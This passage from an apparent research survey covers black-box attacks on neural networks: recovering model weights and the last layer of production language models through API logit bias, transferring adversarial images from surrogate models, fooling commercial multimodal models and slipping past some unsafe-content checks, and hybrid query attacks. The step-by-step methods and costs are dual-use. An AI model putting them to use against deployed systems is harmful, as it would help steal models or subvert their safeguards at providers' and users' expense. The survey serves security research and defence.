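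They then carried out the whole attack using only labels, on small networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The copies gave the same label as the targets on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs, but these inputs were random noise, not images. According to Ito and colleagues, Carlini's team had also demonstrated a complete label-only attack, but on a network with artificially constructed weights.

| Attack | Target returns | Hidden layers | Parameters | Left out of the experiment |
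| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) | Raw scores | One of 128 neurons | About 100,000 | Nothing |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2023) | Raw scores | Eight of 256 | 1,249,802 | Recovery of the weight ratios |
| Carlini and colleagues (2024) | Label only | Three of 256 and one of 64 | 935,370 | Gradient queries, grouping of bends, errors from earlier layers |
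| Ito and colleagues (2026) | Label only | Four or six of 16 | About 14,000, assuming 784 inputs | Nothing |

The complete label-only attack of 2026 worked on networks nearly 70 times smaller than the one in the partial attack of 2024. All four attacks require a fully connected ReLU network whose layer sizes the attacker knows. They also assume high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and an attacker who can send any real numbers as input. An API that accepts ordinary photographs, with 256 levels per colour, would not allow the tiny changes to the input that these attacks need.

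*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026, October draft) recovers as many of the target's weight ratios as possible, then uses distillation to train the rest of the copy on the target's labels. On two CIFAR-10 networks, the copies agreed with the targets on 56.40% and 58.29% of inputs. That was better than distillation alone, but the program also had access to the target's gradients, internal values and true weights.

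On the two smallest test networks, agreement ranged from 98.9% to 99.9%. But when Biswas and colleagues removed the program's access to the true weights during the search for signs, it got more signs wrong, yet agreement stayed high. Training can evidently compensate for wrong parameters, so high agreement does not show that an attacker has recovered the right ones.

### One layer of a language model

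These methods don't work on large language models, which take tokens instead of real numbers as input, use other kinds of layers and are far bigger. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, therefore started from the output. A language model's last layer turns a list of h numbers, called the hidden state, into a logit for every token in the vocabulary:

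logits = W · g(prompt)

Here g stands for all the earlier layers, and W is a matrix called the embedding projection layer. The hidden size h is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary can contain 100,000 tokens. Every list of logits is a combination of the same h columns of W, so if h were 2, the attacker could write any third list as a combination of two earlier ones.

To find the hidden size h, the attacker sends more than h random prompts and counts how many of the resulting lists of logits are linearly independent. Rounding errors can make all the lists look independent, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition, which ranks a matrix's independent directions by size. The sizes drop sharply after the first h. For the open model Pythia-1.4B, this method gave a hidden size of 2,047, give or take one, compared with the true value of 2,048. The same decomposition gives W multiplied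 by an unknown h-by-h matrix. Outputs alone can't fully determine that matrix, because the earlier layers could contain its inverse.

Commercial APIs didn't return all the logits, but OpenAI's returned the logarithms of the five highest probabilities. It also let customers add a "logit bias" to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. The attacker adds a large bias B to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five alongside a reference token R. If y stands for a returned log-probability and z for the original logit, then for each of the four tokens

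zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

For example, if B = 10 and the log-probabilities of the token and the reference token are −0.5 and −5.5, the token's original logit is 5 below the reference token's. Each query gives four such differences. For a hidden size of 2,048, the attacker needs slightly more than 2,048 logits for each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts, which takes about a million queries.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the layer |
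| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the experiments in advance and confirmed all five sizes, but asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the sizes of the gpt-3.5-turbo models. The researchers did not extract the last layer of the models whose extraction costs they estimated, in order to protect the weights. They deleted the data they had collected on the other models.

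All the earlier layers stayed hidden. Without them, an attacker can't compute how a change to the prompt affects the output, so recovering the last layer doesn't give white-box access. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, although its width is a clue to the model's total size.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the paper suggests is to stop customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query. That would make the attack about ten times as expensive but wouldn't prevent it, because an attacker can still adjust the biases and watch which token comes out. Removing logit bias altogether would stop the published attack, but customers use it for legitimate purposes, such as keeping a model's output to a required format.

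In 2024, Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer, because the model is no longer linear there. The 2025 and 2026 work on ReLU networks doesn't provide a way to do this, because it depends on fully connected layers and real-valued inputs.

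## When an attack on the surrogate also works on the target

An attacker who trains or downloads a surrogate, instead of recovering the target's parameters, depends on the attack transferring from the surrogate to the target. Christian Szegedy and colleagues observed transfer in the paper, posted in December 2013, that first described adversarial examples for deep networks. Many images altered to fool one network also fooled networks with a different number of layers or different starting parameters, and even networks trained on a separate half of the data.

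### What the surrogate's gradient does to the target's loss

Write g_S for the surrogate's gradient at a photograph x and g_T for the target's gradient there. The fast gradient sign method, run on the surrogate, changes the photograph by ε · sign(g_S). To first order, the target's loss becomes

J_T(x + δ) ≈ J_T(x) + ε · sign(g_S) · g_T

where the last product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. A pixel value raises the target's loss if the two gradients have the same sign there and lowers it if they don't. The size of each contribution depends only on the target's gradient.

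Suppose a picture has four pixel values, the target's gradient is (4, −3, 2, −1) and ε is 0.1.

| Attack made on | Signs of the change | Change in the target's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The target itself | +, −, +, − | 0.1 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 1.0 |
| Surrogate A | +, −, +, + | 0.1 × (4 + 3 + 2 − 1) = 0.8 |
| Surrogate B | −, −, +, − | 0.1 × (−4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 0.2 |
| Surrogate C | −, +, +, − | 0.1 × (−4 − 3 + 2 + 1) = −0.4 |

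Surrogates A and B both get three of the four signs right, but A is wrong about the pixel value that affects the target least, and B is wrong about the one that affects it most. If the target has two classes and starts with 90% confidence in the right one, its loss is 0.11, and its answer changes when the loss passes 0.69. The attack from surrogate A raises the loss to 0.91 and succeeds. The attack from B raises it to only 0.31, and the attack from C makes the target more confident in the right answer.

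The earlier rule, that a share p of correct signs gives 2p − 1 times the white-box effect, assumed weights of equal size. When the gradient entries differ in size, p is the share of the target's total absolute gradient that comes from entries where the surrogate's sign matches the target's. This share is 90% for surrogate A and 60% for surrogate B. A surrogate's accuracy doesn't measure this share, which helps explain why attacks built on Papernot's inaccurate surrogates worked.

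### Three factors

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the same condition for an ℓ2 budget. The attacker then moves a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, and the target's loss rises by

ε · ‖g_T‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. For a 224-by-224 colour photograph, a surrogate with a cosine of just 0.1 would give the attacker a tenth of the white-box effect, or about 39 times what a random change achieves.

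The first factor in transfer is therefore the size of the target's gradient, which limits what any attack can do. The second is the cosine, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment. The third is the variability of the surrogate's loss, meaning how much the loss at a given picture would change if the attacker had trained the surrogate on a different sample of the same kind of data. If it would change a lot, the attack probably exploits an accident of one training run, which the target is unlikely to share.

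They tested this on MNIST pictures of 8s and 9s. The targets and surrogates learned from separate sets of 5,900 digits, and the attacker made no queries. They trained each type of model with weak and with strong regularisation, a penalty during training that keeps the model simpler and its loss smoother. The table gives error rates on the altered digits, averaged over ten runs. The last two columns also average over twelve targets.

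| Model | Attacked directly, weak regularisation (ℓ2 budget 1) | Attacked directly, strong | Used as surrogate, weak (ℓ2 budget 2) | Used as surrogate, strong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear SVM | 96% | 19% | 22% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 60% | 31% | 51% |
| SVM with a curved boundary | 17% | 10% | 57% | 68% |
| Neural network | 31% | 21% | 56% | 66% |

For every type of model, strong regularisation made the model harder to fool directly and more useful for fooling others. A smoother model has smaller gradients, so a change of a given size affects it less. Its loss is also less variable, so an attack that uses it as a surrogate is less likely to stop at a peak that no other model has. Even with a fifth of the training digits, attacks built on the strongly regularised linear SVM caused an average error of 64%.

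Alignment predicted transfer well. Across pairs of models, its correlation with the ratio of the transferred attack's error rate to the white-box attack's was 0.91. On a second task, hiding Android malware by adding features to the app, the correlation was 0.69. A developer can use alignment to find out which public models would make dangerous surrogates. An attacker without the target's gradient cannot compute it and has to choose surrogates with a stable loss instead.

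Gradient size and variability can also be compared only between models of the same type. In the MNIST test, weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but wasn't the easiest model to fool. The derivation assumes that the loss is nearly linear over the whole change to the input, which is more plausible for these small models than for a deep network.

An attacker can also make transfer more likely by pushing the adversarial example well past the surrogate's decision boundary. If the example only just fools the surrogate, the target may still classify it correctly because its boundary is in a slightly different place. Demontis and colleagues therefore use the whole perturbation budget to maximize the surrogate's error. The constant κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack serves the same purpose.

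### Why the gradients agree at all

It isn't obvious why two networks with different parameters would have similar gradients. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and five co-authors proposed an explanation. They argued that photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the label, and that networks trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns. In their account, an adversarial change adds the pattern for a wrong class, so other networks that use that pattern also respond to it.

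The main evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" is a network trained only on adversarial examples. Each picture had the label that the attack had aimed for, so the labels looked wrong to a person. The network still classified unaltered photographs far better than chance, so it must have learned something from the adversarial changes that is also present in real pictures.

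*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for this common ground inside the models by comparing which of 1,000 pictures the layers of different networks treat as similar. The surrogates were versions of CLIP, an open model that learns to match pictures with captions. The targets in this comparison were two open multimodal models, which answer questions about pictures in text. The most similar pairs of layers were often a little before the end of the network, while earlier attacks had used only the last layer. Adding several late layers of the picture encoder to an otherwise identical attack raised its average success on six commercial models from 60.7% to 71.2%, so attackers can evidently exploit this similarity.

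Shared representations seem to matter for language models too. Rico Angell and colleagues found that distilling a language model on a target's harmless answers made it a better surrogate for attacking that target.

### Ways to improve transfer

A stronger white-box attack can transfer worse. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made untargeted adversarial examples on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tried them on other classifiers. Ten steps of the iterative fast gradient sign method fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of pictures but VGG-16, another convolutional network, on only 36.5%. A single large step fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% and VGG-16 on 54.6%. The iterative attack overfits to the surrogate by finding changes that depend on details of that model. Most methods for improving transfer try to prevent this.

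Momentum carries over the direction of earlier steps:

mₖ₊₁ = μ · mₖ + ∇J(xₖ) / ‖∇J(xₖ)‖₁

The attacker then steps along the sign of m instead of the sign of the latest gradient. Suppose one pixel value's scaled gradients over four steps are +3, −1, +2 and −1, and μ is 1. Without momentum, the pixel value goes up, down, up and down. With momentum, the running totals are 3, 2, 4 and 3, so the pixel value goes up every time. The brief reversals, which are more likely to be quirks of the surrogate, no longer change the direction of the step.

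Another approach is to vary the picture before computing each gradient, for example by resizing and padding it at random or blending in a little of another photograph. A change that works only when the picture is lined up exactly with the surrogate's filters then loses its influence. This dependence on alignment is severe for vision transformers, which cut a picture into a fixed grid of tiles, because a small shift changes the contents of every tile. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two crops that overlapped by 60% produced gradients with a cosine similarity below 0.1.

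They treat each crop's gradient as a shared part plus a part specific to that crop, and average over K crops. If σ² is the variance of the specific part and ρ the average correlation between crops, the variance of the average is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

With ρ = 0.1, ten crops reduce the limit to 19% of σ². A hundred crops reduce it to about 11% but take ten times as much computation. In the experiments, ten crops gave most of the benefit.

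Feature-level methods disrupt the outputs of an intermediate layer, which different networks are more likely to have in common, instead of raising the loss on the final answer. One such method averages the surrogate's gradients over many partly masked copies of the image to find which features matter, then suppresses those features.

The attacker can also alter the surrogate. In 2021, Jacob Springer, Melanie Mitchell and Garrett Kenyon reported that surrogates adversarially trained against very small changes were much better for targeted transfer than ordinary ones. Such training makes a network rely less on the most fragile patterns and gives it smoother gradients, so the result fits the findings of Demontis and colleagues. In their *SoK*, Suya and colleagues list several ways to refine a surrogate, including adversarial training, stopping training early and replacing the network's activation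 functions.

Finally, the attacker can look for a change that fools several surrogates at once (an ensemble), usually by averaging their outputs or losses.

### The February 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested over a hundred of these methods under the same conditions, using 1,000 pictures and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. The table shows the average success rate on four vision transformers, none of which served as a surrogate. The ensemble attacks could use four convolutional networks as surrogates, and the others used only ResNet-50. On the same test, the plain iterative attack succeeded on 12.3% of pictures.

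| Type of method | An early or basic version | The best version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Momentum and other gradient methods | 22.8% | 81.6% |
| Varied inputs | 40.5% | 94.8% |
| Feature-level losses | 24.7% | 73.5% |
| Altered surrogates | 33.9% | 82.0% |
| Ensembles | 54.4% | 71.0% |

Wang and colleagues warn against comparing the five approaches in the table with one another, because an attacker can combine them and because they require different amounts of resources. Most methods in the lower four rows, for example, already include momentum. Comparisons within a row are sounder. They show large gains, but also that several newer gradient methods do worse than an older one, which suggests that their designers had compared them with weak alternatives.

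Attacks succeeded less often against defended models. Nearly every method had a success rate between 39% and 51% against an adversarially trained classifier. Even the weakest attacks reached 39%, so many of the counted successes are probably pictures that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The clearest exception, at 70.8%, used a surrogate fine-tuned so that its gradients follow the distribution of real pictures in each class.

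Wang and colleagues also criticise studies that test adversarial examples with exact decimal pixel values. A real attacker has to save the picture as a file, which rounds those values.

### How much a larger ensemble helps

Most ensemble attacks use a handful of surrogates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, used up to 64, covering many architectures. They ran targeted attacks on 100 photographs with a budget of 8/255, aiming for the labels "cat", "car", "ship", "deer" and "bird", and tested the results on seven other classifiers. The success rate followed

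success = α · log T + C

where T is the number of surrogates, and α and C depend on the target model and the label. Each doubling adds the same amount. If going from one surrogate to two adds 8 percentage points, going from 32 to 64 also adds 8, but takes 32 more models to do it.

The law can't hold indefinitely, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues had to cut the budget to 2/255 to see the trend, since attacks with larger budgets soon reached that ceiling. The fitted curves were typically off by 5 to 6 percentage points. With 100 photographs, chance alone can produce an error of about that size, so other curves that flatten out might fit equally well.

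A theorem gives some support for the trend. If the surrogates were independent random draws from the population of possible targets, the best change for the ensemble would approach the best change for the whole population, with an error that shrinks as 1/√T. The gap in average loss would shrink as 1/T. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogates were not independent, because all were trained on ImageNet, and that the theorem doesn't predict the logarithmic trend.

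Simply averaging many models' gradients also does not give the full benefit. With 30 surrogates, the gradients conflicted so much that they nearly cancelled and the attack stalled. Liu and colleagues found the logarithmic trend only with methods that favour directions the surrogates agree on. An attacker who can query the target can also use its outputs to weight each surrogate, as the next section describes.

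### Transfer to multimodal models

CLIP is a convenient surrogate for commercial multimodal models because it turns a picture into a list of numbers that reflects the picture's meaning, and these models must do something similar before they can write about a picture. The attacker alters a photograph until CLIP's numbers for it resemble those for a different picture, such as one of a cat.

Liu and colleagues used an ensemble of 12 CLIP models as surrogates to attack GPT-4o. They report success rates of over 90% for three of the five target labels, with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

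| Budget | Cat | Car | Ship | Deer | Bird |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8/255 | 58% | 22% | 57% | 40% | 56% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 52% | 91% | 89% | 97% |

The attack counted as successful if GPT-4o's description of the picture mentioned the target object. This standard is loose because the changes themselves can look like the target object. If an attack draws a faint cat over a photograph, a model that mentions a cat is not clearly wrong. The resemblance increased as the ensemble grew, and Liu and colleagues say that at budgets of 16/255 and above the task starts to become image generation. Under a stricter standard, which also rejected badly distorted pictures, the attacks succeeded more than 30% of the time for most labels at 8/255.

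Later models remain vulnerable. Zhao and colleagues used four CLIP models, a budget of 16/255 and 100 picture pairs, and tried to make each target describe the first picture as if it were the second. For the first column of results, GPT-6.1 Sol, also one of the targets, judged whether the answer carried the second picture's meaning. To count in the last column, an answer had to match all the keywords that people had chosen for that picture.

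| Target | Judged successful | All keywords matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 48% |

The attack can thus usually change the general subject of the description, but it controls the details much less often. Adding two surrogates of other kinds raised the judged success rate on the two GPT models to 73% and 75%. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, every transfer attack tested was weak against both models.

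Nie and colleagues tested their attack on 24 multimodal models with 1,000 pictures and three CLIP surrogates. They counted an attack as successful when a language model scored the similarity between descriptions of the altered picture and the chosen picture above 0.5. At 16/255, the attack succeeded on 77.2% of pictures against GPT 5.4, 81.6% against Claude 4.6 and 80.9% against Gemini 3.1. Its lowest success rate was 49.2%, against Seed 2.0. On six commercial models, the average success rate fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 47.7% at 8/255.

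The attack affected answers to questions as well as descriptions. Nie and colleagues tested five of these six models, and an older version of the sixth, on questions about the original photographs. Average accuracy fell from 60.7% when the models saw the originals to 16.1% when they saw the altered versions. In another test, altered pictures got past some models' checks for unsafe content. More reasoning didn't reliably help, since GPT-5.5 was fooled 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% of the time with high reasoning effort.

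Success rates from different studies are hard to compare, even for the same attack. An older attack, AnyAttack, succeeded 28% of the time against GPT-6 Astra in tests by Zhao and colleagues, but only 2.3% of the time against the earlier GPT 5.4 in tests by Nie and colleagues. This gap seems more likely to come from differences in how the two teams ran or scored the attack than from the newer model being easier to fool.

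### Where transfer fails

Targeted attacks on classifiers transfer much less well than untargeted ones. A targeted attack has to produce one particular label, and a change that makes the surrogate answer "fire engine" may make another network answer "bus", or not change its label at all. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the basic ensemble attack made the four vision transformers give a wrong label 54.4% of the time, but a chosen label only 0.6% of the time. One method designed for targeted attacks succeeded on every picture against its own surrogate and on 5.4% against the transformers. The best targeted result on the transformers, 73.7%, came from a method that learns which transformations of the picture to use and was designed for untargeted attacks. Against the adversarially trained classifier, all but one of the targeted attacks succeeded at most 0.3% of the time.

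Most experiments also give the attacker an unrealistic advantage by training the surrogate and the target on the same dataset, with the same balance of classes and often the same architecture. In about 13,000 tests of 14 attacks on three image tasks, researchers varied all three and found that mismatches noticeably weakened the attacks. The benchmark gives an idea of how much architecture alone can matter. It used networks trained to classify ImageNet pictures, and adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 with momentum fooled VGG-16 on 57.9% of pictures but a standard vision transformer on only 14.5%. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture therefore has good reason to include both convolutional networks and vision transformers in an ensemble.

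Attacks that change a model's description of a picture transfer more readily than attacks with some other goals. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues found that images optimised to override the safeguards of some vision-language models rarely worked on others. A wrong description may be easier to transfer because the attacker only has to change how the model encodes the picture, and different models' picture encoders have much in common.

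How attacks are compared also affects which one appears to transfer best. Researchers usually give every attack the same number of steps, but a step that averages ten versions of a picture takes about ten times as long as a step that uses one. Suya and colleagues argue in their *SoK* that attackers care about success within a given time, and show that some attacks do considerably better when they can use the time they save to run more steps.

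Nie and colleagues' attack outperformed a rival attack mostly because it used more computation. At full strength, it took about 245 seconds per picture on one graphics card and succeeded 81.4% of the time on the six commercial models. The rival attack took 79 seconds and succeeded 69.7% of the time. When Nie and colleagues reduced the number of versions per step from ten to three, their attack took 86 seconds and succeeded 71.7% of the time.

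## Using a surrogate and queries together

An attacker can compute a surrogate's complete gradient without querying the target, but it is the gradient of a different model. Querying the target measures it directly, though each query reveals very little. Hybrid attacks take a direction from the surrogate and use queries to correct it where the two models differ.

### Starting from a transferred example

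The simplest hybrid attack sends the target an adversarial example made on a surrogate, and runs a query attack only if that fails. Suppose transferred examples succeed 60% of the time and a query attack takes 1,000 queries. The expected cost is

1 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 401 queries

The real saving may be smaller, because pictures that resist transfer are often harder to attack by query too. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) measured this on a CIFAR-10 classifier in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, an earlier paper from part of the *SoK* team. AutoZOOM alone took 1,203 queries per adversarial example over all the pictures, but 2,143 on those whose transferred examples had failed. At that ratio, the 401 queries above would become about 710.

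A failed example is still useful as a starting point. Suya's 2019 attack works as follows:

1. Run PGD on several local models at once.
2. Query the target with the result, and stop if it succeeds.
3. Otherwise, start the query attack from the failed example, still measuring the perturbation budget from the original photograph.

For the CIFAR-10 images on which transfer failed, the better starting point reduced the number of queries from 2,143 to 781. The table gives queries per adversarial example. The attacks on ordinary models targeted the label with the lowest predicted probability, and those on the adversarially trained model were untargeted.

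| Target and query attack | Transfer rate | Query attack alone | Hybrid | Alone, where transfer failed | Hybrid, where transfer failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, AutoZOOM | 62.8% | 1,610 | 282 | 3,248 | 770 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM | 63.6% | 1,203 | 276 | 2,143 | 781 |
| ImageNet, NES | 3.4% | 18,797 | 14,430 | 19,030 | 14,939 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained, AutoZOOM | 10.1% | 2,632 | 2,532 | 3,117 | 2,997 |

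On ImageNet, hardly any examples transferred, so nearly all of the 23% saving came from better starting points. Against the adversarially trained model, the hybrid attack saved only 4%. Replacing the three ordinary surrogates with two adversarially trained ones increased the saving to about 20%, but those two worked much worse against the ordinary target. None of the 31 combinations of the five surrogates transferred well to both targets. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained may have to try different surrogates on the first few pictures.

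An attacker who needs only a few adversarial examples can use even fewer queries by attacking the easiest pictures first. Suya and colleagues started with the pictures on which PGD fooled the surrogates in the fewest steps. Against the adversarially trained model, they found ten adversarial examples in about 20 queries, compared with 101 in random order. After testing a transferred example for all 1,000 pictures, they ranked the pictures whose examples had failed by the target's scores. Finding ten more adversarial examples then took 1,248 queries, compared with 26,336 in random order.

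### Comparing attacks with the same surrogates

Surrogates help so much that they can make a new query method look better than it is. ODS-RGF, which Yusuke Tashiro, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon published in 2020, uses surrogates to choose varied query directions. It needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. *SoK* repeated the test but let Square Attack use the same four surrogates in the simplest way, by trying a transferred example first.

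| Attack | Success | Average queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Square Attack alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transferred example, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

With equal resources, the older attack needed less than a tenth as many queries as the newer one presented as an improvement on it. The average of 117 queries is probably low because most images fooled the target on the first query.

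### Surrogate gradients as search directions

A surrogate can also guide every step of a query attack. Methods such as NES estimate the target's gradient by testing random directions, and a hybrid version includes the surrogate's gradient among the directions tested. In 2019, Suya and colleagues decided against this because the gradients of their surrogates and targets were almost perpendicular.

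Because images have thousands of dimensions, a surrogate's gradient can be useful even when it is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, show that a surrogate's gradient improves their gradient estimate if its squared cosine with the true gradient exceeds about 2/(πd), where d is the number of values in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine only needs to exceed about 0.014. By the same formula, a surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.1 contributes about as much to the estimate as 48 random directions.

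Choosing how much weight to give the surrogate is difficult. Earlier attacks fixed the weight in advance, which makes too little use of a good surrogate or relies too much on a bad one. Giving the surrogate the same weight as each random direction doesn't work well either. With 200 directions on a CIFAR-10 picture, even a perfect surrogate would leave the estimate with a cosine of only about 0.07 to the true gradient, because the 199 noisy directions would outweigh it. Using random directions alone would give about 0.20.

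PARS-OPT, which Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* in December 2025, measures the weight on the target. The attacker sees only labels and looks for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest to the photograph, as in the sign-flipping attacks, but under the ℓ2 norm. Each round works roughly like this:

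1. On each surrogate, find the boundary along the current direction. The gradient of the Carlini-Wagner margin at that point shows how to turn the direction so that the surrogate's boundary comes closer. This takes no queries to the target.
2. Draw random directions, and make them perpendicular to the surrogates' directions and to one another.
3. Turn slightly towards each random direction and query one picture at the current boundary distance. A wrong label means that the target's boundary is now closer. Combine the random directions into one, using only these yes-or-no answers.
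4. Turn slightly towards the combined direction, then towards each surrogate's direction, and measure the new distance each time by binary search.
5. Move along all of these directions at once, in proportion to how much each shortened the distance.

Suppose the distance is 10. Turning towards the surrogate's direction shortens it to 9.97, and the same turn towards the combined random direction shortens it to 9.99, so the surrogate's direction gets three times the weight. If turning towards the surrogate's direction had left the distance at 10, its weight would be zero, and if the distance had grown to 10.02, the attack would move the opposite way. Binary searches take many queries, so PARS-OPT uses them only for the few directions whose quality varies a lot.

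PARS-OPT also uses momentum, taking its measurements slightly ahead of the current direction. Xu and colleagues prove that the gap to the shortest distance shrinks as 1/T² over T rounds, but only for an idealised version and assuming that the distance is a smooth, convex function of the direction. That assumption may not hold for a deep network.

The experiments tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table shows the average ℓ2 length of the change to each picture, with pixel values from 0 to 1. ARS-OPT is the same method without surrogates.

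| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin Transformer, 2,000 queries | Swin Transformer, 10,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
| PARS-OPT, one surrogate | 14.02 | 3.82 | 29.26 | 5.01 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

They also attacked a CLIP model, counting an attack as successful if the ℓ2 length of the perturbation was below √(0.001d), or about 12.3 for a 224-by-224 colour picture. PARS-OPT with two surrogates succeeded on 48.7% of pictures within 2,000 queries and 78.8% within 10,000. ARS-OPT succeeded on 16.2% and 30.7% within the same limits.

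The choice of surrogate matters as much here as in a pure transfer attack. Ma and colleagues tested Prior-OPT, the predecessor of PARS-OPT, with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. On the closely related ResNet-101, the average change after 10,000 queries was 2.16, compared with 4.75 for a similar attack without surrogates. On Swin Transformer, the surrogate helped much less, reducing the average from 9.90 to 9.63. Adding four more surrogates, all with transformer components, reduced the Swin Transformer average to 2.58.

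Surrogates helped less in targeted attacks. On Swin Transformer, ARS-OPT with random directions from a coarse 56-by-56 grid averaged 8.31 after 10,000 queries, and adding two surrogates worsened the average to 9.83. One likely reason is that the direction towards the chosen label often differs between models. Prior-OPT may then have to target a different label on the surrogate, which makes the surrogate's gradient less relevant.

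### Changing the surrogates to suit the target

An attacker can also use the target's outputs to improve the surrogates. Suya and colleagues retrained theirs on images that the query attack had already sent to the target, so labeling them took no extra queries. With AutoZOOM on MNIST, the transfer rate rose from 60.6% to 74.7%, and the hybrid attack needed 194 queries instead of 282. On CIFAR-10, however, the transfer rate fell from 65.6% to 19.7%, and the number of queries rose from 276 to 459. They suspect that the query images were too similar to one another to train a photograph classifier, the same weakness that limits Jacobian-based augmentation.

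Later attacks refine the idea. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) lists two, LeBA and Simulator, that keep updating a surrogate during the attack. CGAttack, which Song and colleagues review, uses surrogates to learn which perturbations are likely to work, then adapts part of what it learned to the target.

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, leave the surrogates unchanged and adjust only how much each one counts. Their attack, BASES, minimises a weighted sum of the surrogates' losses,

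L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

and uses the target's scores to set the weights:

1. Give every surrogate the same weight, make an adversarial example with PGD, and query the target. Stop if it succeeds.
2. Pick one surrogate. Raise its weight in one copy of the list and lower it in another, then rescale each list so that it adds up to 1.
3. Make a new example with each list and query the target with both.
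4. Keep the list whose example came closer to fooling the target, and repeat with the next surrogate.

With 20 surrogates, the search covers 20 numbers instead of the 150,528 in an image, and one pass through them takes 40 queries. Cai and colleagues tested BASES on 1,000 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and a limit of 50 queries.

| Target | Targeted: average queries | Targeted: success | Untargeted: average queries | Untargeted: success |
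| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-19 | 3.0 | 95.9% | 1.2 | 99.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.8 | 99.4% | 1.2 | 99.9% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 1.8 | 99.7% | 1.2 | 100% |

The query averages seem to leave out failures. If each failure counted as 50 queries, failures alone would add about two queries to the VGG-19 average, leaving too few for the successes. Much of the success comes from the ensemble rather than the search. In a test on 100 images, equal weights fooled VGG-19 on the first query 54% of the time. Adjusting the weights raised the success rate to 96%, which is still a large gain for so few queries.

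BASES needs scores, but an attacker who sees only labels can run the search against another model and send the resulting pictures to the target one at a time, in the order the search produced them. With VGG-19 as that model, the attack fooled five of six other classifiers almost every time. On the sixth, a vision transformer unlike most of the surrogates, the success rate rose from 18% on the first query to 63% after more queries. BASES also changed Google Cloud Vision's top label for 91 of 100 pictures, using an average of 2.9 queries and a perturbation budget of 12/255.

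The attack replaces queries with computation. Making one picture with 20 surrogates took about 18 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The attack also requires many different models for the same task.

### The guarantee in "Contract And Conquer"

None of these attacks is certain to succeed. In March 2026, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) offered a guarantee in *Contract And Conquer*, an attack that trains a new surrogate for each photograph:

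1. Query the target with the photograph and 299 similar ones, and train a small surrogate on the answers.
2. Make an adversarial example on the surrogate, changing no pixel value by more than δ.
3. Query the target with it, and stop if the attack succeeds.
4. Otherwise, add the failed example and the target's label to the training data, and retrain the surrogate.
5. Search again, but only close to the failed example. The distance allowed is t times the distance between the last two examples, where t is slightly less than 1.

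The proof relies on the shrinking distance. Suppose the target correctly labelled the last failed example "cat", so the surrogate has learned to do the same. The next example must make the surrogate answer "dog". Eventually the two examples are so close together that the surrogate's output can't change enough between them to switch labels. The attack must therefore have fooled the target by then. This happens by round n at the latest, where

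δ · tⁿ⁻¹ ≤ ε/γ

Here γ is a limit on how fast the surrogate's output can change, and ε measures how confidently the surrogate predicts the target's labels on its own training data.

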